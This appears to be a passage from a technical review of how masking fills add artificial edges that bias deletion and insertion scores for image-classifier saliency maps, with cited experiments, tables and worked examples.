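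Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, provide the clearest evidence that the layout of the holes matters. They deleted square patches and irregular segments from ImageNet photographs, using two standard algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, to find the segments. They ranked these regions with saliency maps from the Salient ImageNet dataset. The table gives the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve, where a higher value means the network stayed accurate through more deletion.

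| Regions deleted | Fill | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches | Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| 16×16 patches | Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Quickshift segments | Black | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.767 |
| Quickshift segments | Grey | 0.463 | 0.137 | 0.787 |
| SLIC segments | Black | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.657 |
| SLIC segments | Grey | 0.418 | 0.234 | 0.702 |

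Deleting irregular segments lowered accuracy fastest when the most salient segments, those most relevant to the object, went first, as one would expect. But deleting square patches lowered it fastest in random order. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient patches tend to lie next to each other, so deleting them leaves one large hole, whereas deleting random patches leaves scattered holes that look like a maze or crossword.

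Class entropy supports this explanation. With black patches, the average entropy over the whole curve was 2.57 when patches were deleted in random order and 4.57 when the most salient were deleted first. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even spread over about 13 and 97 classes.

The choice of fill mattered less than the shape of the regions. When regions were deleted in random order, switching from black to grey patches raised the area under the curve by about a third, from 0.181 to 0.240. Switching from black patches to black Quickshift segments more than doubled it. The comparison is rough because the curves are plotted by regions deleted rather than pixels, and Quickshift segments vary in size. Segments also tend to follow contours in the photograph, so some of their borders fall on existing edges.

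Balasubramanian and Feizi also masked a square in the middle of a dog photograph and plotted the output of ResNet-50's first group of convolutional blocks. When they filled the hole with zeros at every layer, a bright line appeared along its top edge. They suspect that the abrupt change from image to zeros triggers edge-sensitive filters. The line disappeared when they filled the cells next to the border with averages of their neighbours. This is the result expected from the arithmetic of boundary steps, though it comes from a single image.

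### Masks that create their own evidence

In these experiments, the masks resembled a maze by accident. An optimiser can find masks that mislead a network far more efficiently. For example, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask for a photograph of a cup to suppress GoogLeNet's top five predictions at once, using constant, noise and blur fills together. The resulting mask had elaborate swirls along the rim of the cup, and the network no longer recognised the image.

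Dabkowski and Gal's nearly invisible "tabby cat" mask would be useless as a saliency map because it does not show which parts of the cat the classifier used.

Such masks aren't obviously mistakes. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts reveal something real about a network's behaviour, but they object that images like these almost never occur in normal use, and that a saliency map should describe how the network handles ordinary photographs.

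Artefacts can also support a class. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, searched for masks that kept as little of an image as possible while preserving the classifier's prediction. For a photograph of a barn, a mask with no smoothness constraint drew the outline of a barn that was not in the photograph. They define explanation artefacts as artificial edges and measure them with a hallucination score:

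hallucination score = (edge pixels in the masked image that are not edges in the original) / (edge pixels in the original).

For example, if an edge detector marks 5,000 edge pixels in a photograph and 1,000 new ones after masking, the score is 0.2. On 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-18, masks without smoothness constraints scored extremely high, while very smooth masks scored close to zero. The score measures only how many edges are added, not whether the classifier responds to them, so a high score does not prove that the prediction is wrong, though a low one is reassuring.

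### How smoothness limits the artefacts

Fong and Vedaldi counter artefacts by changing what the search minimises. In a slightly simplified form, it is

λ₁ Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ Σ|∇m|³ + average of f(x′) over small random shifts.

The first term keeps the deleted area small, the middle term is the smoothness penalty, and the last term favours a low class probability. If a mask drops from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring pixels, the smoothness penalty for that step is 1³ = 1. If it falls gradually, by 0.1 at each of ten steps, the total is 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01, a hundredth of the penalty for the sharp border.

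Jitter randomly shifts the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask. After a shift, swirls that depend on exact alignment with the rim of a cup should stop working, but a broad patch should still hide the cup.

The mask's low resolution also limits its detail. The search adjusts a grid of only 784 values, compared with 50,176 in a full-size mask. The program then enlarges this grid eightfold in each direction and blurs the result, so the mask cannot contain a line one pixel wide.

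Dabkowski and Gal made it harder to trick the classifier in two more ways. Their masks come from a neural network trained on 250,000 images, so a trick that works on only one photograph is of little use. They also varied the fill at random during training, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise. To score the finished maps, they cut out the smallest rectangle containing the salient region, enlarged it to the classifier's input size and checked whether the classifier still recognised the object. This method uses no fill, so the crop has no border between kept and deleted pixels, although stretching it can distort the object's proportions.

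Penalties require someone to choose their weights, and different weights give different masks. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) replaced the penalties with fixed limits. They searched for the most effective mask of a given area, such as 10% of the image, among masks with a guaranteed level of smoothness. To build such a mask, the program spreads each marked point into a small disc that is flat in the middle and fades towards its edge. Where discs overlap, it keeps the larger value. They proved that the resulting mask never changes faster than the profile of a single disc. With a constant fill, this also limits the extra edge term, (x − b)∇m.

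Kolek and colleagues point out that a smooth mask cannot separate a fine detail from whatever lies next to it. Their alternative, ShearletX, splits the image into shearlets, which are small, elongated wave patterns at many scales and angles, and masks those instead of pixels. A sharp edge needs strong shearlets at very fine scales, and a mask can only weaken the shearlets already there, so it cannot create a new edge. Kolek and colleagues proved this for idealised continuous images. On real digital images, ShearletX created slightly more artificial edges than smooth pixel masks but far fewer than unconstrained ones.

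These methods limit the effect of added edges on the search for a saliency map, but a deletion test still leaves hard borders around the pixels it deletes. Jain and colleagues produced maps for ResNet-50 with a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method that included the smoothness penalty, then blacked out the top-ranked patches. Neither these maps nor those from LIME did better than random ones.

### The claim that networks tolerate masking

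Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. They acknowledge that classifiers are not normally trained on masked images, but say in a footnote that trained networks "continue to work fine on masked inputs", especially for images. If that were generally true, the evidence that deletion adds to an image would be a minor problem for deletion tests.

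Some of their own results support the claim. They tested a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart. A map of random numbers scored 0.45 on both deletion and insertion, which means the network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.45 as pixels disappeared in random order. Danese and colleagues' random map scored 0.152 for deletion on images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that deletion lowers the correct class's probability less when the images are easy to recognise.

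Other results in the same paper count against the claim. Gupta and colleagues argue that the positions of grey pixels can themselves carry a signal, and they show this with two images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures. Their network classified one image as "ship" and the other as "bird", each with a probability of at least 0.99. They then searched for masks that would support a wrong class, "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird, each of which started with a probability of at most 0.00001. With the optimised masks, the probabilities averaged about 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for "frog" over the insertion curve. The search penalised masks that were not smooth, so smoothness reduces such effects but does not rule them out.

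This led Gupta and colleagues to propose a measure called soundness. A method is sound if it cannot find convincing masks for classes to which the network assigns a low probability. In one photograph of a desk, the network gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13. A mask made with a weak smoothness penalty raised the average probability of that class to 0.29, while a penalty ten times stronger gave 0.15. On Imagenette, their method's soundness score was 0.84 with the stronger penalty and masks enlarged from a quarter of full resolution. It fell to 0.65 with the weaker penalty and to 0.58 with full-resolution masks. Improved soundness is therefore a reason to use smooth masks, regardless of how natural they look to people.

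The ship and bird masks are worst cases, like the swirls on the cup, but Jain and colleagues' patches were random and still caused large shifts. The claim is too broad for image classifiers in general, but it could be true of particular networks, and training makes a large difference.

### Newer training methods and newer models

Jain and colleagues trained their ResNets for 90 passes through ImageNet, varying the images only by random cropping and mirroring. Many later networks are trained on more heavily altered images, using Cutout, which blanks out squares, or *CutMix* (2019), which pastes in rectangles from other images. Both methods made a network considerably more accurate on ImageNet images with zeros in the centre or everywhere except the centre. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although it adds no blank regions to the training images.

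One possible reason is that both methods add straight edges unrelated to the correct label. *FMix* (2020) notes that every image in CutMix training involves a square edge. A network trained on such edges in every class could learn to ignore them. *VoronoiPatches* (2022) warns that deep networks may instead rely on the artificial boundaries. The occlusion results favour the first possibility, but they involve a single hole with four straight sides, which has far less border than dozens of scattered patches.

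Balasubramanian and Feizi tested scattered patches on a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe whose image alterations include grey regions. The loss of accuracy shrank dramatically, and the network was at least as accurate on images with grey or black holes as it was with their own specialised masking method. But for some classes, such as sunglasses, it still seemed to use the shape of the hole as a clue, despite having trained on grey regions.

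Less sensitivity to artificial borders may also partly explain why the ResNet-50 with modern training did better in Burgert and colleagues' shuffling experiment. Two networks with the same architecture can respond very differently to the same black patches, so "ResNet-50" does not sufficiently describe the classifier in a deletion test.

The problem still appears in more recent work. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked photographs that transformers classify correctly if they discard the masked patches, while ResNet-50 assigns the same photographs to plausible but wrong classes. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the errors happen.

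Newer architectures are not always robust to occlusion either. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares different ways of adapting CLIP to the same task. Training only a new final layer made the network markedly less robust than using CLIP without further training. Training the whole network recovered part of the loss. Some of the difference arises because robustness was measured relative to each network's own accuracy on unobstructed images. Even so, the results suggest robustness depends on how a network was adapted as well as on its architecture.

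Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found missingness bias in a vision transformer trained to detect tumours in brain scans. The transformer correctly predicted "tumour" for a complete scan, but predicted "healthy" after they blacked out irrelevant patches, although the tumour was still visible. The same shift appeared across the dataset, even when they kept the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. Many brain scans already have black backgrounds, so an unfamiliar colour probably doesn't fully explain the shift.

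They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q(k) ln[q(k)/p(k)],

where p(k) is the fraction of complete images that the classifier assigns to class k, and q(k) is the fraction after deletion. Suppose a classifier predicts "tumour" for half of the complete scans but only 10% of the masked ones. Then D = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. If the predictions on complete images are spread evenly over all classes, D is simply the drop in class entropy from its maximum. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, however. If as many scans change from "tumour" to "healthy" as the other way round, D stays at 0.

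Sridhar and colleagues corrected much of the bias without changing the transformer. They trained a linear adjustment to convert the transformer's raw class scores for a masked image into its prediction for the complete image. This reduced the class shift and improved accuracy at every level of deletion. The scores for masked scans must therefore still have contained useful information about the correct class, which gives some support to the optimistic view of masking. The adjustment is harder to apply to ImageNet, where 1,000 classes would require 1,001,000 adjustable values and a large set of masked images to fit them. The researchers say it is still unknown how the bias varies with the diversity of a dataset and the architecture of a network.

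## How the new edges distort deletion scores

Most papers use the deletion test to compare saliency methods, so the harm from missingness bias depends on whether deletion adds more evidence for some saliency maps than for others. If the fill lowered the curve by the same amount for every map, the scores would be wrong but the maps would still be in the right order.

### Two parts of a deletion score

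Each drop in a deletion test combines the effect of losing pixels with the effect of the fill, and the same split applies to the whole curve. Let D be the area under the measured curve and V the area that true removal would give. Let E be the average of v(K) − f(x′) over the test, which is the extra drop that the fill causes. Then

D = V − E.

For two saliency maps of the same image, A and B,

D(A) − D(B) = [V(A) − V(B)] − [E(A) − E(B)].

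The test measures only the left side. The last bracket is zero if the fill does equal damage for both maps, which is most likely when they delete regions of similar size and shape. If A is really the better map, it still ranks above B unless the extra drop that the fill causes for B is larger than A's true lead.

For every map, the deletion test starts with the untouched image and ends with only fill, so differences in E between maps come only from the steps in between. Rescaling the curve by its end points, as *FRInGe* does, cannot correct these differences.

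Suppose a row of four pixels all have the value 1. A made-up classifier computes their weighted sum, with weights of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, then subtracts 0.1 times the size of each step between neighbours. We treat the weighted sum alone as the score that true removal would give. Map A ranks the pixels in the correct order (1, 2, 3, 4), and map B swaps the middle two (1, 3, 2, 4). The table shows the classifier's score as a deletion test sets the pixels to 0 in each map's order.

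| | None deleted | 1 deleted | 2 deleted | 3 deleted | All deleted | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, true removal | 1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Map B, true removal | 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.480 |
| Map A, measured | 1 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Map B, measured | 1 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.355 |

Map A would score better if the pixels were truly removed, but map B scores better on the test. Their measured curves differ only after the second deletion, when A has created one step and B has created three. In a real network, the effect of a step varies from place to place, and some steps raise the class score instead of lowering it.

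The size of E also depends on whether the test records probabilities or raw scores, because evidence for another class can lower a class's probability without changing its raw score. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, found that the best deletion order for probabilities is not quite the best for raw scores, and they advise researchers to decide in advance which they want to explain.

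### Scattered and compact maps

Deleting isolated pixels can create 56 times as many boundary pairs as deleting a single block of the same area. It should also remove less information, because each deleted pixel usually resembles the neighbours that remain. A scattered map should therefore barely lower the score under true removal, but it may lower the score quickly when deleted pixels are replaced with a constant fill.

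Wang and Wang tested this by deleting random patches, 1 to 32 pixels wide, from ImageNet photographs and recording a ResNet-18's predictions. For the same deleted area, smaller patches made the predicted probability fall faster. Deleting a random 10% of a 224×224-pixel image creates about 18,000 boundary pairs on average with single pixels and about 500 with 32-pixel patches.

This result means that the effect of deleting a pixel must depend on what happens to its neighbours. The pixels were chosen at random at every patch size, so the choice of pixels cannot explain the result. Nor can the fill's colour alone, because if a classifier simply added up a separate contribution from each pixel, deleting a random tenth of the image would lower the total by a tenth on average, whatever the patch size. Edges are a likely reason, though fine speckle may also disturb a network in other ways, for example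 by changing the texture of every surface at once.

The score fell more slowly with blurred fills than with zero fills, and the gap narrowed as the patches grew. Edges don't explain all of that gap, because blurring a single pixel leaves it close to its original value, whereas blurring a 32-pixel patch removes much more detail. Wang and Wang accept that blur may keep the score high partly because it leaves information in the image.

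A scattered map can also score well because it picks out small details that a coarse map misses. Changing the fill can help show whether a good score comes from these details or from added edges. When Wang and Wang deleted individual pixels, switching between zero, the mean colour and blur greatly changed the scores of Integrated Gradients and of plain gradient maps, which rank pixels by how strongly a small change would affect the class score. The scores of Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, changed much less between zero and blur. This fits the idea that scattered maps gain more from edges, but blur also restores more of an isolated pixel than of a large region.

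Deleting pieces of the same shape for every map gives a cleaner comparison. Wang and Wang divided each image into 49 patches of 32×32 pixels and measured the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, where a larger gap is better. The table gives their results for ResNet-18.

| Saliency map | Zero | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 16.22 | 17.38 |
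| Plain gradient | 11.52 | 11.45 | 10.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.28 | 10.51 | 10.04 |

Grad-CAM ranked first under all three fills, and no method's result changed much. Any advantage of the gradient-based maps must therefore lie in details smaller than 32 pixels, which this version of the test cannot detect. To claim such an advantage, a researcher would need to show that it remains when the fill and the layout change.

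Wang and Wang conclude that the fill can have a negligible effect when a test deletes large patches. Their results broadly support this, but not for every network. On AlexNet, RISE ranked fifth of eight methods with a zero fill and first with a mean-colour fill. Agreement between fills is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a black patch and a blurred one could mislead a network to a similar degree.

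### The aim of fooling the classifier

Petsiuk and colleagues kept constant fills for deletion, despite the risk of adding misleading evidence, because in deletion "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". They explain that blurring a tiny region does not help with this, since a good classifier can usually infer the missing details from the surroundings and the coarse information left by the blur.

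Elsewhere in the same paper, they give deletion a different purpose, which is that removing the cause of a decision should force the classifier to change it. These two aims can conflict. Black squares can quickly fool the classifier into labelling a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, but this reveals little about why it recognised the flatworm.

The objection to blur is partly right, because if a blurred region still contains information about the object, the test will underestimate that region's importance. But the point about the surroundings supports blur. If a classifier can infer a small region from its neighbours, truly removing that region would do little harm either, so a small drop in the score is the correct result. A constant fill may produce a larger drop, but only by adding something to the image.

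Petsiuk and colleagues applied the same fills to every method they compared. This would make the comparison fair if each method's maps created similar borders, but the borders probably differed. Their table compares LIME, which ranks whole regions of similar colour, with RISE, whose maps vary smoothly.

Wang and Wang consider most-relevant-first deletion especially vulnerable because an unfamiliar-looking image lowers the score, and a low score counts as a success in this order. In least-relevant-first deletion, the same damage counts against a map. They therefore prefer the least-relevant-first order, or the difference between the two.

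### Random deletion and other controls

Researchers often check a saliency map by comparing it with random deletion. According to *EvalAttAI* (2023), a map performs well if its accuracy curve drops significantly faster than the random one. This comparison assumes that the fill does about as much damage in both cases, but deleting pixels in random order creates almost as many edges as possible. With 10% of pixels deleted, it produces about 90% of the boundary pairs that the same number of isolated pixels would.

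A compact map can therefore highlight the right region and still score worse than a map of random numbers, as occlusion did in Danese and colleagues' comparison. Scoring worse than random deletion does not prove that a map is uninformative. Scoring better is stronger evidence for a compact map than for a scattered one, because a scattered map creates about as many edges as random deletion does.

Better controls would match the map's layout. A test could delete random patches of the same size as the regions in the map, or use a map made for a different photograph. The second option keeps realistic shapes, but the map would still be partly related to the image because photographers often centre their subjects.

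In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) used a Sobel edge detector as if it were a saliency method. It served as a control, alongside 100 random deletion orders, because its output depends on the image but not on the classifier. Their classifier was a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and they deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time. The edge detector ranked low when they deleted the most relevant pixels first, but it was among the best when they deleted the least relevant first.

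Tomsett and colleagues point out that replacing every pixel along an edge with the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but does not remove the edge. The outline may stay visible as a line of fill. E can then be negative, because the classifier still receives information that true removal would have taken away. Random colours disrupted the outline more, and the edge detector's most-relevant-first score improved. Added borders can therefore make a map look better or worse, depending on whether they confuse the classifier or preserve the information the test was meant to delete.

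Jain and colleagues used a stronger set of controls to test LIME. They deleted the patches that a map ranked highest and recorded how many images kept their original prediction. A good map should make predictions change quickly. For each classifier they compared four maps:

- the classifier's own LIME map
- a LIME map from a network with the same architecture, trained from a different random start
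- a LIME map from a different architecture
- a random map

On ResNet-50, all four maps changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. On a small vision transformer that skipped deleted patches, however, the transformer's own map changed predictions fastest, followed by the map from the second copy of the network. The random map and the ResNet-50 map had little effect.

LIME makes its maps by overwriting parts of the image, so ResNet-50's own maps may have been poor. When Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours, the maps for ResNet-50 agreed on the top patches hardly more often than random maps did. But the transformer's maps also did no better than chance on ResNet-50, and it would be surprising if the patches that mattered most to one accurate classifier were no more important than random ones to another.

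Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out made the four maps distinguishable, and the network's own map ranked first. Retraining changed both the LIME maps and the classifier's response to the test, so this result can't be used to determine how much each contributed to the earlier failure. But the test can separate good maps from bad ones when the ResNet-50 has been trained to handle black patches.

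### Rankings that change with the fill

Picard and colleagues found that the order of saliency methods on the deletion test changed greatly from one fill to another. They compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet validation images and 11 fills. The fills included black, the dataset's mean and median colours, the image's own average colour, random colours, two kinds of noise, and shuffled pixels. Two others scrambled the strengths or positions of the waves that make up the image. The order was similarly unstable for a vision transformer tested with nine fills.

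A researcher could therefore make a method look better by choosing a suitable fill, even unintentionally. But these changes in ranking do not show how much of the problem comes from edges, because a fill also changes the brightness of each deleted pixel. A linear classifier isolates the brightness effect, because deleting a pixel lowers the score by the pixel's weight times the difference between its original value and the fill. For example, a classifier with weights w = (1, 3) gives the two-pixel image x = (0.9, 0.4) a score of 2.1.

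| Fill | Drop from deleting pixel 1 | Drop from deleting pixel 2 | Best pixel to delete first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Pixel 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | Pixel 1 |

With a fill of 0.5, deleting pixel 2 brightens it and raises the score to 2.4. Edges cannot cause this reversal, because the classifier has no term for differences between neighbouring pixels. To detect an edge effect, an experiment needs to hold the fill constant and change the layout, as Wang and Wang did with their random patches.

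Picard and colleagues proved that, with a zero fill, the best deletion order for a linear classifier ranks pixels by weight times value. The result is correct, although the published proof writes the coefficients in reverse. A pixel deleted last contributes to the score at almost every step, so the pixels with the largest contributions should be deleted first. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients all give this order when they also use zero as their reference. With a reference of 0.5, Integrated Gradients would give the best order for a fill of 0.5. A method can therefore gain an advantage just because its reference matches the test's fill.

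Their result for noise is reversed. For a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, they conclude that the best maps rank pixels by weight, largest first. But this noise averages 0.5, so deleting a pixel raises the score by half its weight on average. In the example, the score rises by an average of 0.5 for pixel 1 and 1.5 for pixel 2. The lowest curve therefore comes from deleting the smallest weights first, and their ranking gives the highest. If the noise replaces the pixel instead, as it does in their list of experimental fills, it acts on average like a constant fill of 0.5. Their broader claim that the fill determines the best method still holds, as the comparison of fills of 0 and 0.5 shows.

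The same arithmetic explains why black and white fills can favour completely different pixels. Filling a pixel with black lowers a linear classifier's score only if the pixel's weight is positive, and filling it with white lowers the score only if the weight is negative. *A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) splits gradient maps in a similar way, into one map of pixels that would raise the class score if they became brighter and another of pixels that would raise it if they became darker.

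For a pre-trained ResNet-18 on Imagenette, the first map scored 0.21 on black deletion, where lower is better, against 0.28 for an ordinary gradient map that ignores the sign. The second scored 0.20 on white deletion, against 0.26 for the ordinary map. Both maps also beat the ordinary one on the other networks tested, including ConvNeXt. By construction, no colour value can raise the network's score both by becoming brighter and by becoming darker, so a map needs different information to do well on each test.

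Llorente and colleagues argue that separating the maps makes the effect of the fill clear, because the researcher knows whether each deletion should raise or lower the class score. This works for brightness but not for borders, because a white pixel next to dark fur creates a strong edge whatever the sign of the pixel's gradient.

Picard and colleagues offer one reason to trust deletion more than this instability suggests. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing its features inside the network with those of ordinary images. About 80% of the area under the deletion curve came from steps where the image was still fairly normal. They suggest that deletion could be reliable if the fill removes information well.

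However, the area under the deletion curve grows fastest while the class probability is high, so most of it will usually come from the early steps, before the prediction collapses. The finding does not explain why it collapses. Two maps may also differ mainly in how soon the collapse happens, and then its cause determines which map scores better.

Tomsett and colleagues found that deletion tests rank saliency methods inconsistently from image to image, even when the same fill is used throughout. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. For most-relevant-first deletion with the mean colour, alpha reached only 0.37 for the four real saliency methods, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. With random colours, it was at most 0.13. A precise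 average over thousands of images may therefore still be a poor guide to which map is best for a particular image.

Englebert and colleagues also warn that individual images can produce outliers, and they recommend always inspecting the maps themselves. Inspection may catch an obviously broken map, but it cannot show that a map is faithful to the model. A map that highlights the road in a photograph of a car may look wrong but still be correct if the model relied on the road.

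### Maps optimised for the score

Several recent methods search directly for maps with good deletion or insertion scores. They are a useful test of the scores because an optimiser can find maps that score well without ranking the pixels correctly. In the earlier four-pixel example, the correct order scored 0.400, but the orders 2-4-1-3 and 3-1-4-2 both reach the lowest possible score of 0.325. The latter puts the second most important pixel last.

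Wang and Wang's method, TRACE, searches for the best order in which to delete an image's patches. With 49 patches there are about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders, so it uses simulated annealing. Over 5,000 rounds, it repeatedly swaps two patches, keeps swaps that improve the score, and sometimes keeps a worse order to avoid getting stuck. On ResNet-18 with a zero fill, TRACE's gap between the two deletion orders was 31.69, about twice Grad-CAM's 16.24.

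The existing methods fell far short of the best possible score, but a better score did not always mean a better map. When TRACE optimised only the most-relevant-first curve, its orders did extremely badly in the least-relevant-first test, because deleting the patches it had ranked as unimportant made the probability fall quickly. Orders optimised for least-relevant-first deletion did well in both tests.

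Wang and Wang attribute the failure to unfamiliar images and report that the maps became noisier as the patches shrank. With only 16 large patches, the most-relevant-first maps highlighted meaningful parts of the object. Some of this also has a simpler explanation. Once the first few deletions have brought the probability close to zero, the order of the remaining patches hardly affects the score, so the search could rank important patches near the bottom even if deletion added no edges.

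*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a condition under which optimising the area is justified. The best set of pixels of each size must contain the best set of the next smaller size. The order with the best area then also gives the best set at every size. A classifier that adds up separate contributions satisfies this condition.

The edges that a fill adds can prevent any single ranking of pixels from giving the best deletion at every size. In the four-pixel example, true removal gives pixel 1 as the best single deletion and pixels 1 and 2 as the best pair. With the fill, the best single deletion is pixel 2, because it creates two steps, but the best pair is pixels 1 and 3, which creates three. That pair leaves out pixel 2, so no single ranking can produce both.

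With large patches, the condition may be close enough to true. Wang and Wang divided images into 16 patches and found that TRACE gave almost the same results as a search that could choose a completely new set at every step. But those patches are 56 pixels wide and create far fewer edges than individual pixels would.

Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps by optimising the area under the insertion or deletion curve. Their maps also pass a randomisation test, which checks that a map changes when the classifier's weights do. The test rules out methods that merely trace outlines in the photograph, but not maps that score well because of the edges the fill adds, since the classifier's response to those edges also depends on its weights.

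Schinagl and colleagues took more precautions against such shortcuts in *Learn to Rank*. During training, they ranked square regions instead of single pixels, and randomly varied the grid's size and position so that the network could not adapt to one set of borders. They also penalised isolated peaks in the map. To make the ranking trainable, they replaced hard masks with soft ones that can partly delete a region, which also makes some boundary steps smaller.

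For a vision transformer on ImageNet, their maps had an average deletion score of 0.138 across three fills, against 0.142 for the best competing method. Three extra rounds of optimisation on each test image lowered their score to 0.122. Those rounds optimise the same kind of score that the evaluation measures, so the improvement is weak evidence that the maps are more faithful.

The results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, are harder to interpret. Deletion improved from Grad-CAM's 0.275 to 0.174, but insertion worsened from 0.627 to 0.591, even though training gave both scores equal weight. A map that better identified important pixels would normally improve both. Some of the deletion gain may come from borders or other effects of the fill, or Grad-CAM's smooth regions may help its insertion score.

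Schinagl and colleagues also checked their maps with measures they had not optimised. On 5,000 images, their maps scored best on ROAD, which estimates deleted pixels from their neighbours. On a measure that also accounts for how much importance a map gives each region, they came second to MDA, a slower method that optimises each image separately. MDA also outlined objects better, though a faithful map need not follow an object's outline.

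Their most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which they knew what the classifier should be using. They added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and retrained the vision transformer, which then classified every sunglasses image with a circle correctly. The mapping network was trained on the original transformer and had not been given any images with the circle. Its maps highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses at first, but shifted towards the circle within five rounds of optimisation on the retrained transformer. The paper shows example images of this shift but does not report how often it occurred.

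## How the new edges distort insertion scores

An insertion test on a constant canvas begins with an image that has no edges, so the first borders that the test creates appear among few other edges. Suppose the first step restores a block of 22×22 pixels, about 1% of a 224×224 image. The block contains 924 pairs of neighbouring pixels, whose differences come from the photograph. Another 88 pairs straddle the block's border, and they make up 8.7% of all the pairs that can differ. If a deletion test overwrote the same block, the border pairs would make up only 0.09%, because the rest of the photograph would still be there.

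The colour differences at the border are also large. On a canvas of the mean colour, they are typically about 58 levels in the red channel, much more than the usual difference between neighbouring pixels in a photograph, so the outline of the restored region is the strongest edge in the image. A scattered map is a more extreme case. If the first insertion restores 484 isolated pixels, all 1,936 neighbouring pairs that can differ consist of a restored pixel and a canvas pixel, and none of the edges come from the photograph.

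### The balloon and the blurred canvas

In Petsiuk and colleagues' balloon example, a classifier identifies an oval of restored pixels on a constant canvas as a balloon, perhaps one with a picture printed on it. If the photograph shows a dog, this error lowers the insertion score, even if the map marks exactly the pixels the classifier used. If the photograph shows a balloon, the outline raises the score, and the map gets credit for evidence the test added. The example is hypothetical, but Gupta and colleagues' ship and bird masks show that the positions of grey pixels can support a class.

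Added edges that lower the class probability improve a map's deletion score but worsen its insertion score.

Petsiuk and colleagues' blurred canvas weakens the added edges. The step at the border is then the difference between a restored pixel and the blurred pixel next to it, which is small where the photograph is smooth and larger near an existing edge. For example, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours turns the row 50, 50, 50, 150, 150, 150 into 50, 50, 83, 117, 150, 150. Restoring the last three pixels gives 50, 50, 83, 150, 150, 150, with a step of 67 at the border.

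The restored region is also sharper than its surroundings, a pattern that InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to. The network might therefore respond to a restored patch of road as it would to a foreground object, but this is a guess based on how such units behave, not a measured effect on insertion scores.

Petsiuk and colleagues also report that the blurred canvas gave higher scores for every method. That could mean the blur misleads the classifier less, but scores would also rise if the canvas already contained evidence for the class, as when a blurred goldfish is still an orange shape in water. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) shows photographs that the network VGG19 classifies correctly with only 6.4% of the pixels sharp, but the blur supplies the rough colours and layout of the rest.

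The rescaling that Martino and Tschiatschek use removes this head start, but the test still measures the value of restoring fine detail. If a classifier recognises goldfish mainly by their colour, restoring the fish may add little to the score.

Some insertion tests still start from a constant canvas. Trędowicz and colleagues use the average value of each colour channel, and their method has the highest insertion scores on both vision transformers they tested (64.9 and 66.3). The balloon problem applies fully to these tests.

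### Where the insertion score comes from

Unlike a deletion test, which starts from a photograph and gradually moves away from it, an insertion test starts far from any photograph and may accumulate most of its score before the image gets close to one. Suppose the probability climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9 as the test restores the first 20% of the pixels, and then stays there. The total area under the curve is 0.81, and 80% of it accumulates while at least 18% of the image is still canvas.

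Picard and colleagues measured how unusual such images are for a ResNet-50. They used a nearest-neighbour distance,

d(x′) = minᵢ ‖φ(x′) − φ(xᵢ)‖,

where φ(x) is the list of features that the network computes for an image x, and the xᵢ are ordinary images. Comparing features instead of raw pixels shows what is unusual for that particular network. They tracked this distance through insertion and deletion runs with different fills, and marked the steps that supplied 80% of the area. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike those the network was trained on. Deletion showed the opposite pattern.

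They seem to have chosen the 80% share for their plots, so "most of the score" is a safer reading than a precise percentage. The distance also has no natural cut-off between ordinary and unusual images. It doesn't isolate the effect of edges either, since a plain grey canvas has no edges and is still unlike any photograph.

An unusual image does not always mislead a network. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50 networks on images with many regions painted in the mean colour. The network with modern training still predicted the correct class confidently, while the one with standard training did much worse.

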